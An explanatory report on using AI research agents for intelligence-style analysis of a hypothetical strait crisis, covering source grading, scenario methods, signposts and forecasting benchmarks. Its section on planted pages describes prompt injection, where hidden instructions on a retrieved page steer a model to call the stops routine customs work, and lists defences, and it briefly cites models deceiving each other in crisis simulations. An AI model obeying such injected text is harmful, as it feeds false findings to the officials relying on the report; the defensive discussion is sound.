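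### Grading the source and the information

A claim that matches its source is still only as reliable as that source. Intelligence services grade sources and information with the Admiralty code, which *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) describes. The code uses one of six letters for the reliability of the source and one of six numbers for the credibility of the information. The letters below follow a US Army field manual, as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Intelligence source and information reliability*.

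| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable, no doubts | 1 | Confirmed by independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable, minor doubts | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable, some doubts | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable, significant doubts | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable, a history of invalid information | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Unknown, too little information to judge | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

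The official rules, which Dragos reproduces, require officers to consider a source's reliability and the credibility of its information independently. A source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. Officers find this separation hard, and in experiments since the 1960s their two grades have tended to correlate.

The coast guard's spokesman might get a C for reliability, because he has given valid information before but has a motive to slant it. His claim about the destinations might get a 2 for credibility, since port records support part of it and nothing contradicts it. If the port authority confirms the destinations of the remaining ships, the claim's grade improves to 1, but the spokesman's stays at C. The letter applies to the spokesman, not the newspaper, so an agent that graded the newspaper would mistakenly give the claim a B.

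Under the rules, an item that markedly conflicts with a target's established behaviour gets a 5. The first report that the coast guard had closed the strait might well get one. A system that filters out low grades would then delete the warning the ministry most needs, so a 5 should prompt another search.

Agents can probably help more with the number than with the letter, because they can compare a claim with everything else in the notes. The letter depends on the source's record, which a web search may not reveal. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) reports that a Llama model rated one site's credibility as low on the grounds that it could find no information about the site. This confuses a source that can't be judged (F) with an unreliable one (E). The model also gave a medium rating to a local English newspaper that the ratings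 service Media Bias/Fact Check rates highly. These are single examples, but mistakes like these would be harmful in the strait case, where a small port newspaper may be closest to the event.

Ready-made credibility ratings cover only some sources. Media Bias/Fact Check covers about 8,000 sites, according to *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), and *WildSEEK* (2026) describes it as limited to Western sources. The 2025 study leaves unrated sites out of its credibility rates. If the strait report cited 20 sites and nine of the ten rated ones had good ratings, its rate would be 90%, even though half the sites were unrated.

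In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) grade 3,996 individual cited pages on eight measures, including accuracy, objectivity, freshness and accountability. They report that their model judge's scores closely match experts' scores. Their 100 questions include shopping and social topics, so this agreement may not hold for a coast guard's press releases.

The ministry's analysts could sensibly keep a list of known sources with a letter for each, while the system gives an F to any source not on the list. An agent can then propose the number and show the passages that support it. Using both a letter and a number is better than using the single trust score in the Predictive Defense trial, which could not show that a trusted source had reported something improbable.

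### Planted pages, old pages and hidden instructions

A government or an oil trader can publish a false account of the stops, hoping that research agents will repeat it. *Attacks by Content* (2025) treats this as a security problem and recommends source criticism, the method historians use to decide which documents to trust. The agent gathers evidence about whoever is making the claim and follows fixed rules when it finds none or the evidence conflicts. In the strait report, the rule could be that a claim with no identifiable observer may appear only as an allegation.

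The quality of the writing is a poor guide to whether a report is correct. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), a study of agents that endorse manipulated pages, gives a separate score for how credible an answer seems to a reader who does not know the subject, whether or not it is correct. The ministry's reviewers may be such readers when the report covers customs law.

An agent may also favour one kind of source over another. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tests this by giving models conflicting but equally plausible facts from different kinds of source, such as newspapers, governments and social media. The ministry could run a small version of this test by giving the analyst agent two counts of the tankers, seven from the coast guard and six from a local newspaper, and then swapping the labels. If the agent accepts the coast guard's count both times, it is relying on the label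 alone.

Machine-written pages make circular reporting harder to detect. A program can easily find copied sentences, but a language model can turn one news report into fifty articles that share almost no sentences. Shared details are a better sign of a common source, especially shared mistakes such as a misspelt ship's name. Whether anyone named on a page saw the event or holds a record of it matters more than whether a machine wrote the page.

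Old pages can mislead unintentionally. For example, "The coast guard has released all the ships" may refer to an incident two years ago. The system should therefore record when the event happened, when the page appeared and when the agent read it for every source. A count of detained ships may be out of date within a day, while a customs law may stay the same for years. Saved copies also matter because pages disappear. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 were no longer accessible.

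Finally, a retrieved page can contain instructions meant for the model, sometimes in text that a human visitor cannot see. This is called prompt injection. A language model receives its task and the page as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction on the page to describe the stops as routine customs work. A system can remove invisible text, mark retrieved material as data and flag pages that address an AI system. These filters will miss some attacks, so the system should also limit what the agent that reads the web can do. That agent should not be able to open confidential files or send messages outside the system. It should pass on only a short record with the claim, the exact passage and the link, so that later agents do not see the rest of the page. These measures do not stop a false news story that contains no instructions and looks like any other.

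### The checks in order

Automated fact-checkers already do some of this checking. Loki, the fact-checker in *WildSEEK*, splits a text into claims, selects those worth checking, writes search queries, retrieves evidence for and against, and gives a verdict. These steps do not establish who observed a reported event or whether two sources are independent.

Numbers need particular care. *Beyond fabrication* (October 2026) describes an automatic check that compares the numbers in papers written by AI agents with the agents' own results. One difficulty is that the same number often appears for different quantities. A search for "seven" in a news story might find seven crew members when the claim is about something else.

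Several of the checks also need a record of the run, which many systems do not provide. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Autonomous Research Agents* that only 38% of 24 systems for scientific research had released the random seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run. They also warn that a citation may not have been checked even if the agent can search and criticise its own work.

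The procedure below starts with the checks that take the least effort. A citation that fails step 2 or 3 needs no further work unless the claim is important enough to look for another source. People should spend their time on the key claims first.

| Step | Check | Can it be automated? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Split the sentence into single claims and list the citations for each | Yes, by a model |
| 2 | Confirm that every link is in the log of the run and that the system saved the page | Yes, by a program |
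| 3 | Find the exact passage that supports each part of the claim | Yes, but a person should read the passage for a key claim |
| 4 | Compare the date of the event with the dates of the page and the search | Yes, if the page gives its dates |
| 5 | Follow the credits back to whoever saw the event or holds the record | Partly; a person may have to telephone |
| 6 | Grade the source and the information separately | Partly; analysts set the letter and an agent proposes the number |
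| 7 | Merge sources with the same origin and count those that remain | Partly; an agent finds likely copies and a person decides |
| 8 | Search for evidence against the claim | The search, yes; a person weighs the result for a key claim |
| 9 | Keep, reword or delete the claim, and record the reason | Only for minor claims |

The claim about the seven tankers passes the first four steps. At step 5, an agent follows both stories to the dispatch and the spokesman, and at step 7 the two citations become one source. At step 8, a search of the port records finds four of the ships. The report can then state:

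> The coast guard's spokesman said all seven tankers were bound for our ports. Port records confirm this for four. We have found no independent record for the other three.

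## How agents build scenarios

The ministry asked what may happen over the next 90 days, which checking sources cannot settle. A forecast is a statement that someone can later mark right or wrong, such as "There is a 70% chance that the strait will be open on day 90." A scenario describes how the present situation could develop into one possible future. With several scenarios, the ministry can plan what it would do in each, including those it thinks unlikely.

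The usual example of scenario planning is the oil company Shell. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) recounts that Shell's planners wrote a set of scenarios in the early 1970s, ranging from oil producers restricting supply to uninterrupted growth. When the oil embargo came in 1973, Shell's leaders had already thought through a disruption.

The same paper collects the criteria that planners use to judge scenarios. A scenario is plausible if it could happen, even if it is unlikely. It is internally consistent if its parts can all be true together, so a scenario can't have a strait closed and normal deliveries passing through it. It is relevant if it affects something the reader cares about, in this case the ministry's oil supply. It is challenging if it contradicts what the reader expects.

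The scenarios in a set must also differ in substance. If inspections delay each cargo by five days in one scenario and seven in another, and the ministry's stocks cover both delays, the two count as one scenario. Together, the scenarios should cover the main uncertainties. The ministry does not know whether the coastal state's government or a local commander ordered the stops, so a set in which every scenario assumes a government order is incomplete.

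### Crossing two uncertainties

In the simplest method, the analyst agent lists every unknown that could change the ministry's decision. For the strait, the list might include who ordered the stops, whether the governments will reach an agreement, whether the coast guard will use force, what insurers will charge and whether other countries will send warships. The agent then removes any item that mostly follows from another, as insurance premiums follow from the use of force. It picks the two most important remaining uncertainties, gives each two possible answers and combines the answers into four scenarios.

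| | The coast guard does not use force | The coast guard keeps tankers out by force |
|---|---|---|
| **The governments reach an agreement** | Settlement within weeks | An agreement that the coast guard ignores |
| **They reach no agreement** | Prolonged inspections | Forcible closure |

The top right cell is contradictory only if the coast guard obeys its government. If a local commander is acting alone, the cell describes something that could happen. A model asked to tidy up the table would probably delete the cell because it looks like a contradiction. Before deleting any cell, the agent should therefore write down the assumption that makes it impossible.

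Crossing two uncertainties is quick and easy to explain, but it leaves out all the others. It also does not guarantee that the stories will differ. An agent asked for four scenarios may write four texts with different details and the same ending. Asking several models may not help much, because they share many errors.

### One scenario for each ending

Polyscene, a planning program built by Abdelwahed and colleagues, avoids such duplicates by defining in advance what counts as a difference. It contains no language model. An analyst lists the actors, what each wants, and what each can do under what conditions. The analyst also picks the drivers, the uncertainties that separate one future from another. The program then searches every chain of events up to a set length and returns one chain for each combination of driver values it can reach.

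The program rejects a chain of events if an actor does something that neither serves its aims nor responds to another actor, if an event is unconnected to the others, or if the chain ends in an outcome the organisation already expected. Suppose the talks fail in one chain about the strait and inspections follow, while in another the inspections come first and wreck the talks. Both end in the same state, so the program keeps only one. Because it does not rank chains by likelihood, familiar futures have no advantage.

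In their main example, Abdelwahed and colleagues started the program from the situation on 1 January 2021, with China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as actors. The drivers were whether each of the 15 pairs of countries was at war. With chains of up to five events, the program returned eight outcomes, and five pairs were at war in at least one of them. Three of those five pairs had fought by 1 January 2026 (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten had.

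Five pairs picked at random would include all three wars only about 2% of the time. But the starting data already classed Iran as hostile to Israel and the United States, so a plain list of hostile pairs would have included two of the three. The definition of war was also broad enough to include a two-day exchange of strikes.

The scenarios' outcomes were more convincing than the events leading to them. In the scenario that ends with Russia's attack on Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for support against Russia. In a second example, on shipping routes, the program's output included the possibility that container lines might divert from the Suez Canal, as they did from December 2023. The cause in the scenario was a blockage that the authorities later cleared, whereas the real cause was attacks on ships in the Red Sea. Preparing for the diversion would have benefited a company, but watching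 for a blockage would not have warned it that the diversion was coming.

The program also missed the stoppages at European car plants in January 2024, when diverted ships delivered parts late. Abdelwahed and colleagues explain that this outcome takes more than five events, but allowing seven produced no new outcomes. For the Strait of Hormuz, the closest match to the ministry's case, none of the three outcomes occurred within the five years. That does not make them bad scenarios, because plausible events don't always happen.

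The researchers checked the outcomes themselves against dated news reports, and they call the exercise an illustration and not a test. A language model could perhaps draft the list of actors and actions, which takes a person a lot of work, while a program like this one makes sure that the endings differ. The researchers did not try that combination.

### Cross-impact balance

With more than two uncertainties, the number of combinations grows quickly, and most make no sense. Cross-impact balance, a method from 2006, identifies the ones that do. The analyst lists the uncertain factors and the possible states of each, then scores how strongly each state of one factor promotes (up to +3) or hinders (down to −3) each state of the others.

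A scenario about the strait needs at least three factors: the talks, the coast guard's conduct and foreign warships. The scores below are invented. Each row shows how one state influences the states in the columns.

| | Talks succeed | Talks fail | Stops end | Inspections | Closure | Warships stay away | Warships escort tankers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Talks succeed** | | | +3 | −1 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
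| **Talks fail** | | | −2 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Stops end** | +2 | −2 | | | | +2 | −2 |
| **Inspections** | −1 | +1 | | | | +1 | −1 |
| **Closure** | −2 | +2 | | | | −3 | +3 |
| **Warships stay away** | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | | |
| **Warships escort tankers** | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +2 | | |

A scenario z picks one state for each factor. For every state l of a factor j, the method adds up the influence of the states that z picks for the other factors:

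θⱼ,ₗ(z) = Σ Cᵢ→ⱼ(zᵢ, l), summed over all factors i other than j

C is the table of scores and zᵢ is the state of factor i. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor, no other state has a higher total than the one in the scenario.

One possible scenario combines failed talks, inspections and no warships. For the coast guard, the rows "talks fail" and "warships stay away" add up to −2 for an end to the stops, +2 for inspections and 0 for a closure. Inspections have the highest total, so this part of the scenario is consistent. The other two factors are also consistent, because inspections favour both failed talks and the absence of warships.

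Now let warships escort the tankers. The coast guard's totals become −3, 0 and +3, so the scores favour a closure and the scenario is inconsistent. Of the 12 possible combinations, only three pass:

- the talks succeed, the stops end and warships stay away;
- the talks fail, inspections continue and warships stay away;
- the talks fail, the coast guard closes the strait and warships escort the tankers.

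These correspond to settlement, prolonged inspections and forcible closure, but the quality of the result depends on the scores. The table gives escorts a +2, meaning that they make a closure more likely, but an analyst who believes that escorts deter the coast guard might change this to −2. The closure scenario, which the ministry most needs to prepare for, would then fail the check and be dropped. The method may be most useful for showing people which score to debate.

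### A panel of experts played by one model

In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had a language model supply all the scores. The paper, which has not been peer-reviewed, uses Germany's energy transition to 2050 as its example. Gemini 3 Flash Preview played five experts, on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. Ross and Ross instructed the experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, but required them to settle on one answer for each item.

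The panel chose 15 factors with three states each, which allows about 14 million combinations and requires 1,890 scores. It also gave each score a confidence level. The program then ran 10,000 simulations in five-year steps, randomly varying the scores, with wider variation where the panel was less confident. In the strait example, this would show how often the closure scenario still appears after small changes to the table.

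The same model next played ten stakeholders, including industry, consumers and environmental groups, who chose one of four candidate pathways. Three more simulated experts turned that pathway into numbers for energy models. No person intervened at any stage, and no outside expert judged the result. A reader could check every score against the complete record of the discussions, but this would take a long time because the record is more than 250,000 words long.

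A panel like this is fast and cheap, and it gives reasons for each score. But a single model writes all the opinions, so the experts' agreement is weak evidence that a score is right. Ross and Ross mention that a different model could play each expert. The instructions also shaped the outcome. The stakeholders were told to prefer pathways that reach net-zero emissions by 2050, and the panel picked one that does. A ministry that asked its agents to favour a peaceful outcome would probably get a scenario that ends in a settlement.

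Ross and Ross warn that a scenario can pass the consistency check and still not make sense as a story. A smooth story can also make a chance event look like a cause. In the chosen pathway, German climate policy becomes stricter in 2045 because of a random draw in the simulation. Emissions then fall sharply, so the sequence reads like cause and effect.

### Agents that play the actors

Simulation starts from the people and organisations involved. For the strait, one agent would play the coastal state's government, and others the ministry, the tanker owners and a country with warships nearby. Each agent receives a briefing with its actor's aims and only the facts that the actor would know. In each round, which might cover two weeks, the agents choose their moves and a referee agent decides the results. All the agents then receive a description of the new situation. After about six rounds, the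 90 days are over, and the system runs the simulation again to test whether events take a different course.

In one run, the government might publish inspection rules, the ministry might refuse to recognise them, and by day 90 the tanker owners would be used to the delays. In another, a tanker captain might refuse to stop and the coast guard might open fire. The owners would then keep their ships in port, effectively closing the strait although nobody had decided to close it. The best reason to run a simulation is that the other two methods would not easily have produced this route to a closure. However, the share of runs that end in a settlement depends on how the model plays the actors, so 70 settlements in 100 runs would not mean that a settlement is 70% likely.

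In *Agentic World Analysis (AWA)*, Zeng, Voinov and colleagues (2026) combine agents that play stakeholders with agents that act as experts. They tried the system on the Dutch nitrogen crisis, a long conflict over pollution from livestock farming, and simulated the years 2026 to 2041 in three five-year rounds. In each round, five stakeholder agents, including a farmers' representative and the editor of a right-wing news outlet, stated their positions in turn. The agriculture minister spoke last and decided on the policy. Three expert agents then searched for evidence and assessed the social, environmental and economic effects. Another agent combined their findings into two scenarios that differed in how one major uncertainty turned out. The system picked one at random as the starting point for the next round, although a user can also choose.

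Two options in each of three rounds give eight possible paths. Zeng and colleagues followed two to keep the example simple. In one, farmers stop sabotaging the monitoring equipment in return for money. In the other, the monitoring collapses and a later government restores it. Both end in managed stability by 2041, but the branches they did not follow included a complete breakdown of governance. The ministry should therefore look at the rejected branches as well as the finished stories.

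Qwen 3.5 Max wrote the scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluated them on seven criteria that it had proposed itself. It rated the scenarios strong on four criteria, including story coherence and use of evidence, and adequate on the other three. Zeng and colleagues report no evaluation by outside experts, although the procedure they recommend for serious use includes one.

In its evaluation, Claude warned against mistaking a coherent story for a reliable prediction. In one scenario, groundwater clean-up goes 40% better than a Dutch government institute's models predict. The figure is an assumption, but its precision makes it look like a finding. Such details make a scenario easier to believe but less likely to come true. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only about a one-in-three chance of happening (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

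### How models play states

Agents that play governments may also have habits that the governments do not share. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues let language models run eight fictional countries that could negotiate, trade, arm or attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The models tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Developers have since replaced those models, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

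*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, March 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students at US universities. Both played the same four crisis exercises, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. For each actor, they chose one economic, one security and one political action from a list. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students in 25 to 54% of cases, with Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 closest. In the second round, they did so in 16 to 33% of cases.

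The lists had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' about 17 to 33% of the time. By the second round, the models were therefore hardly better than chance at reproducing the students' choices. Part of the drop may have occurred because the students saw and discussed the first-round results before choosing again, while the published prompt asked each model to choose for all the actors in both rounds in a single answer. The students were also not government officials, so a model that disagreed with them was not necessarily less realistic.

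All six models chose more severe actions in the second round, yet they explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation. Solopova and colleagues conclude that the models may represent adversarial reasoning poorly. That is possible, but GPT-4o labeled the explanations, people reviewed only a subset of the labels, and the most common label covered deterrence as well as de-escalation. Solopova and colleagues also mention a 2026 study by Kenneth Payne in which newer models played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis and deceived each other, so models can evidently act as adversaries in some settings.

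Across these studies, models' behaviour depends on the model, the instructions and the list of possible actions, so the studies do not show that models are generally too aggressive or too peaceful. For the strait, each actor should have its own agent, which should see the results of one round before it plays the next. The ministry should also repeat the runs with a different model in the government's role. If the government gives way in nearly every run with one model and hardly ever with another, the settlement scenario depends on the choice of model. Someone who knows that government should then decide which moves are believable.

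### Analytic techniques as instructions

Human analysts use other techniques, such as the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which they list several explanations and look for evidence against each one. A developer can easily add such a technique to an agent's instructions. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this improves the hypotheses that models propose. Their test is relevant here because scenarios start from competing explanations of the present.

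In one study, researchers took 988 research papers, accident reports and similar documents, removed the conclusions and asked 15 models what might explain the remaining facts or be worth investigating. In one condition, the models answered directly. In the other, they could first apply any of 12 techniques from a handbook for intelligence analysts. A language model, Seed 2.0 Pro, compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned its verdicts into chess-style ratings.

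The techniques helped some models and harmed others. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model without them, gained 88 points. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two strongest, lost almost 60, about as much as its lead over the hypotheses taken from the original documents. Across all the models, the effect was almost unrelated to how well a model did without the techniques (a correlation of −0.10). One fault the researchers observed was "candidate compression", which suggests that good hypotheses dropped out as the models worked through the steps.

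In 1,500 comparisons, the judge's ranking of the models was close to that of human experts (τ = 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings), but the agreement was much weaker in biomedicine (0.53). The ratings measure how well grounded, varied and useful the hypotheses are, not whether they are correct, and none of the cases was about international politics. Zhong and colleagues' work is still a good reason for the ministry to run its analyst agent with and without a technique on a few past crises before making the technique compulsory. The agent should also save its full list of explanations before it eliminates any.

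### Three scenarios for the strait

The methods complement one another. The ministry's agents could use the matrix to find the combinations that hold together and the simulation to find out how each might come about. A person should approve the scores and strike out steps that nothing in the evidence suggests. For the strait, the result could be this set:

| Scenario | How it could come about | What it takes for granted |
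|---|---|---|
| **Settlement within weeks** | The governments talk, the coastal state releases the tankers, and the coast guard goes back to ordinary patrols | The government either did not order the stops or has a demand that the ministry can meet |
| **Prolonged inspections** | The talks stall, the coast guard publishes rules and checks every tanker, and deliveries arrive late but do arrive | The government gains more from controlling the traffic than from stopping it |
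| **Forcible closure** | The talks fail, a tanker refuses to stop, the coast guard opens fire, and owners keep their ships away | The government accepts the loss of trade, or cannot control what happens after the first shots |

The scenarios leave out the case in which the coast guard ignores an agreement. The report should include a sentence on this omission and the reason for it, which is the assumption that the coast guard would obey an order to stop. If the ministry learns that a commander has already disobeyed such an order, that case needs its own scenario.

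## Signposts, probabilities and implications

The ministry has three scenarios for what could happen in the strait. It still needs early signs of which one is unfolding, a probability for each, and an account of how each would affect its oil supply.

### Signposts in assumption-based planning

Signposts in this sense come from a planning method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army. The Army had been planning up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends, which works badly when the future is very uncertain. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the new method. Planners start instead from an existing plan, list the assumptions it depends on and pick out those that events could overturn. For each of these they look for a signpost, "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption".

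One of their examples comes from Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for a gas field in the North Atlantic. The plan assumed that gas prices would hold, which depended partly on an informal agreement among European countries to limit the Soviet Union to 35% of their market. Shell's planners reasoned that the limit would be lifted only if the Soviet Union opened up, and they identified people who might lead that change, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. Eight years later the limit was only beginning to look doubtful, so the signpost gave Shell plenty of notice. However, the example was chosen after it had proved successful, and nobody counted the signposts that appeared without the expected change following.

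Some assumptions have no such signpost. Participants in a workshop for the Army looked for a single event that would show the Army was losing its leading role in keeping world order, and found none. If the United Nations stepped into a conflict in place of the United States, that would be some evidence, but Dewar and colleagues thought even seven such interventions in a row would not settle the matter. In such cases, the planner has to decide beforehand which combination of events will count.

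Dewar and colleagues also require a signpost to be genuine, because an opponent may stage events to mislead. Speeches are easy to stage, but an insurer is unlikely to cancel its cover for tankers just to mislead, because it would lose business.

Training slides by the consultancy Proactive Worldwide (2019), based on a handbook by Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, rank indicators by whether analysts can observe them, whether they are diagnostic and whether they are timely. A usable signpost also needs a threshold and a date. Here is how the five tests apply to the insurers:

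| Test | Question | Answer for the strait |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | Can the ministry see it happen? | Yes, if insurers publish their cancellations |
| Timely | Does it come early enough to act on? | Yes, if insurers cancel before the shooting starts |
| Diagnostic | Is it much more likely under one scenario than under the others? | Yes, under a closure |
| Threshold | How much of it counts? | Three of the five main insurers |
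| Date | By when? | Day 30 |

The finished signpost reads, "By day 30, at least three of the five main insurers of tankers in the strait cancel their cover." Without a date, the ministry could never count the absence of cancellations as evidence, because the insurers could still cancel later.

Someone also has to watch for the event. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) names the tracking of conflict indicators as one of the two most promising uses of AI in this field. An agent can read insurers' notices every morning for 90 days, which few officials would do.

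Writing signposts is harder than monitoring them, as a recent RAND report on the arrival of human-level AI illustrates. Language models did most of the drafting of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), and researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The report recommends concrete triggers tied to observable indicators, such as the point at which AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. This trigger has a numerical threshold, but the report notes that AI companies are best placed to measure the share and may be reluctant to publish it, so most readers might never know that the threshold had been crossed.

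### How far a signpost moves the probabilities

A signpost's diagnostic value depends on how much its probability differs between scenarios. Suppose the analyst agent starts with probabilities of 0.5 for a settlement, 0.3 for prolonged inspections and 0.2 for a closure. It then estimates how likely the insurers are to cancel under each. Bayes' rule combines the two sets of numbers:

P(scenario | signpost) = P(scenario) × P(signpost | scenario) / P(signpost)

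P(signpost) is the sum of the products on the right for all three scenarios. The table applies the rule to the insurers and to hostile speeches by the coastal state's ministers.

| | Settlement | Inspections | Closure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Chance that insurers cancel | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | |
| Product | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| **Probability after they cancel** | **0.17** | **0.30** | **0.53** | 1 |
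| Chance of hostile speeches | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
| Product | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| **Probability after the speeches** | **0.47** | **0.32** | **0.21** | 1 |

The cancellations raise the probability of a closure from 20% to 53%. The speeches raise it by one percentage point, because ministers would probably make them even if they were heading for a settlement. If the cancellations haven't happened by day 30, the probability falls to about 6%.

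Suppose an agent proposes five signposts of a closure that an official would probably find sensible: hostile speeches, angry articles in the state press, a summons to the ministry's ambassador, a naval exercise and a rise in the oil price. If all five have the same probabilities as the speeches and occur independently, seeing them all raises the probability of a closure only to 26%. They also cannot distinguish a closure from inspections, since they are equally likely under both. In practice they are not independent, because one government order could produce the speeches, the articles and the summons. Those three together would then provide little more evidence than one.

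Asking a model what would happen before a closure naturally produces a list like this. The agent should instead estimate the probability of every signpost under every scenario, including the settlement, which can reveal better signposts. For example, if the ministers made no hostile speeches, the probability of a settlement would rise to 67%. The absence of hostile speeches would therefore be a better signpost than their presence, though it would be rare.

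The results depend on how accurate the estimates are. If the chance of cancellation under inspections is 0.5 instead of 0.3, the same event raises the probability of a closure to 44% and that of inspections to 42%. The ministry should therefore get these estimates from at least two people, or two different models, and check whether the conclusion holds with each set. The calculation also assumes that one of the three scenarios will happen. It therefore gives any other outcome, such as the coast guard ignoring an agreement, a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Reserving a few percent for "something else" avoids this.

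### Probability words

Readers usually get probabilities in words. In 1951, US intelligence called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent later used the phrase in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* to show how hard it is to convey an exact judgment in such language. In a CIA survey, analysts most often took "highly likely" to mean 90%, while policy staff most often took it to mean 80%.

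To avoid such misunderstandings, ODNI gives each term a range in Directive 203:

| Probability | Term | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

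Analysts should take all their terms from one column of the scale, or explain that terms from both columns mean the same. A contributor to The Cipher Brief finds the scale cumbersome and writes that analysts rarely use it. The scale is also coarse. A closure with a 20% probability falls on the border between "very unlikely" and "unlikely", and "likely" covers everything from slightly better than even to 80%. An agent has to work out a number for the signposts anyway, so the report can print that number next to the term.

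### Calibration and the Brier score

A number also makes it possible to score the forecast. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose the system gave an 80% chance that the strait would be open on day 90, 60% that the coast guard would publish rules, and 30% that a third country would send warships. The strait stayed open, the rules appeared and no warships came. The score is

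(0.2² + 0.4² + 0.3²) / 3 ≈ 0.097

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A single forecast is little evidence of accuracy, but signposts provide more forecasts to score, and they can be scored sooner. The table above implies a 30% chance that the insurers cancel by day 30, and the ministry can score that forecast two months before it learns what happens to the strait.

The score measures both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose six of 20 events happen. One forecaster gives every event 30%. Another gives 10% to ten events, one of which happens, and 50% to the other ten, five of which happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores better, at 0.17 against 0.21. Because the first forecaster gives every event the same probability, the ministry can't use those forecasts to decide which threats to treat differently.

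### How well agents forecast

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,417 yes-or-no questions that date from October 2025 and had answers by the end of December, a period close to the ministry's 90 days. The agents searched a saved collection of about 15 million documents, which keeps out most later information. The researchers work for FutureSearch, which builds forecasting agents. In their test, BTF-2, "refinement" is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

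| Agent | Brier score | Calibration error (lower is better) | Refinement (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

These figures imply that forecasting the overall share of "yes" answers for every question would have scored about 0.20. The Opus agent improved on that by about a third. Grok had the best calibration but the worst score, as can happen when a forecaster gives much the same probability, such as 30%, for every question.

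On 1,367 of the questions, the researchers averaged four forecasts: two from separate runs of Opus and one each from Gemini and GPT-5.4. Averaging improved the score from 0.130 for Opus alone to 0.125. FutureSearch's own forecaster, which averages several runs and corrects for known biases, among other steps, scored 0.119. Averaging the four forecasts achieved almost half of that forecaster's improvement over Opus with no special design, even though models share many of their errors.

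Liptay and colleagues also gave the models research summaries prepared in advance and did not let them search. Opus's score worsened from 0.131 to 0.153 (lower is better), while the other three models' scores changed by at most 0.005. A model that forecasts well after its own research may therefore do worse as the analyst in a system where it works from other agents' notes. Prepared summaries do not always make forecasts worse, since Gemini scored 0.129, the best result for any single model, with the same summaries and more detailed instructions.

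Repeating a forecast does not reliably expose a mistake. Liptay and colleagues ran the Opus agent eight times on each of 200 questions chosen for their difficulty. All eight runs were on the wrong side of 50% for 45% of the questions. Some of these forecasts may have been reasonable, with surprising outcomes. In other cases, the agent may have lacked the crucial information every time.

### Where agents misjudge governments

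Skilled human forecasters examined 130 of the Opus agent's worst forecasts. They judged most to be high quality but found serious reasoning errors in 24. The agent misread leaders' incentives or misjudged whether leaders would do what they had announced.

One forecasting question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would hold a national strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. Their union had started a two-week warning strike. Its president said the next phase would be total, but he also said at the same press conference that the union would still meet to decide. The agent estimated the probability of a strike at 72%, and at 75% in a second run. FutureSearch's better forecaster estimated 30%, because negotiations were making progress and the union usually gave the government time after a warning strike. The union suspended the warning strike within days and signed an agreement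 in December. An agent that read a coast guard threat in the same way would overestimate the chance of a closure.

Another error could have the opposite effect. The agent sometimes explained why the most extreme version of an outcome was unlikely, then lowered the probability of milder versions too. For example, reasons to doubt a total closure of the strait don't make months of inspections less likely.

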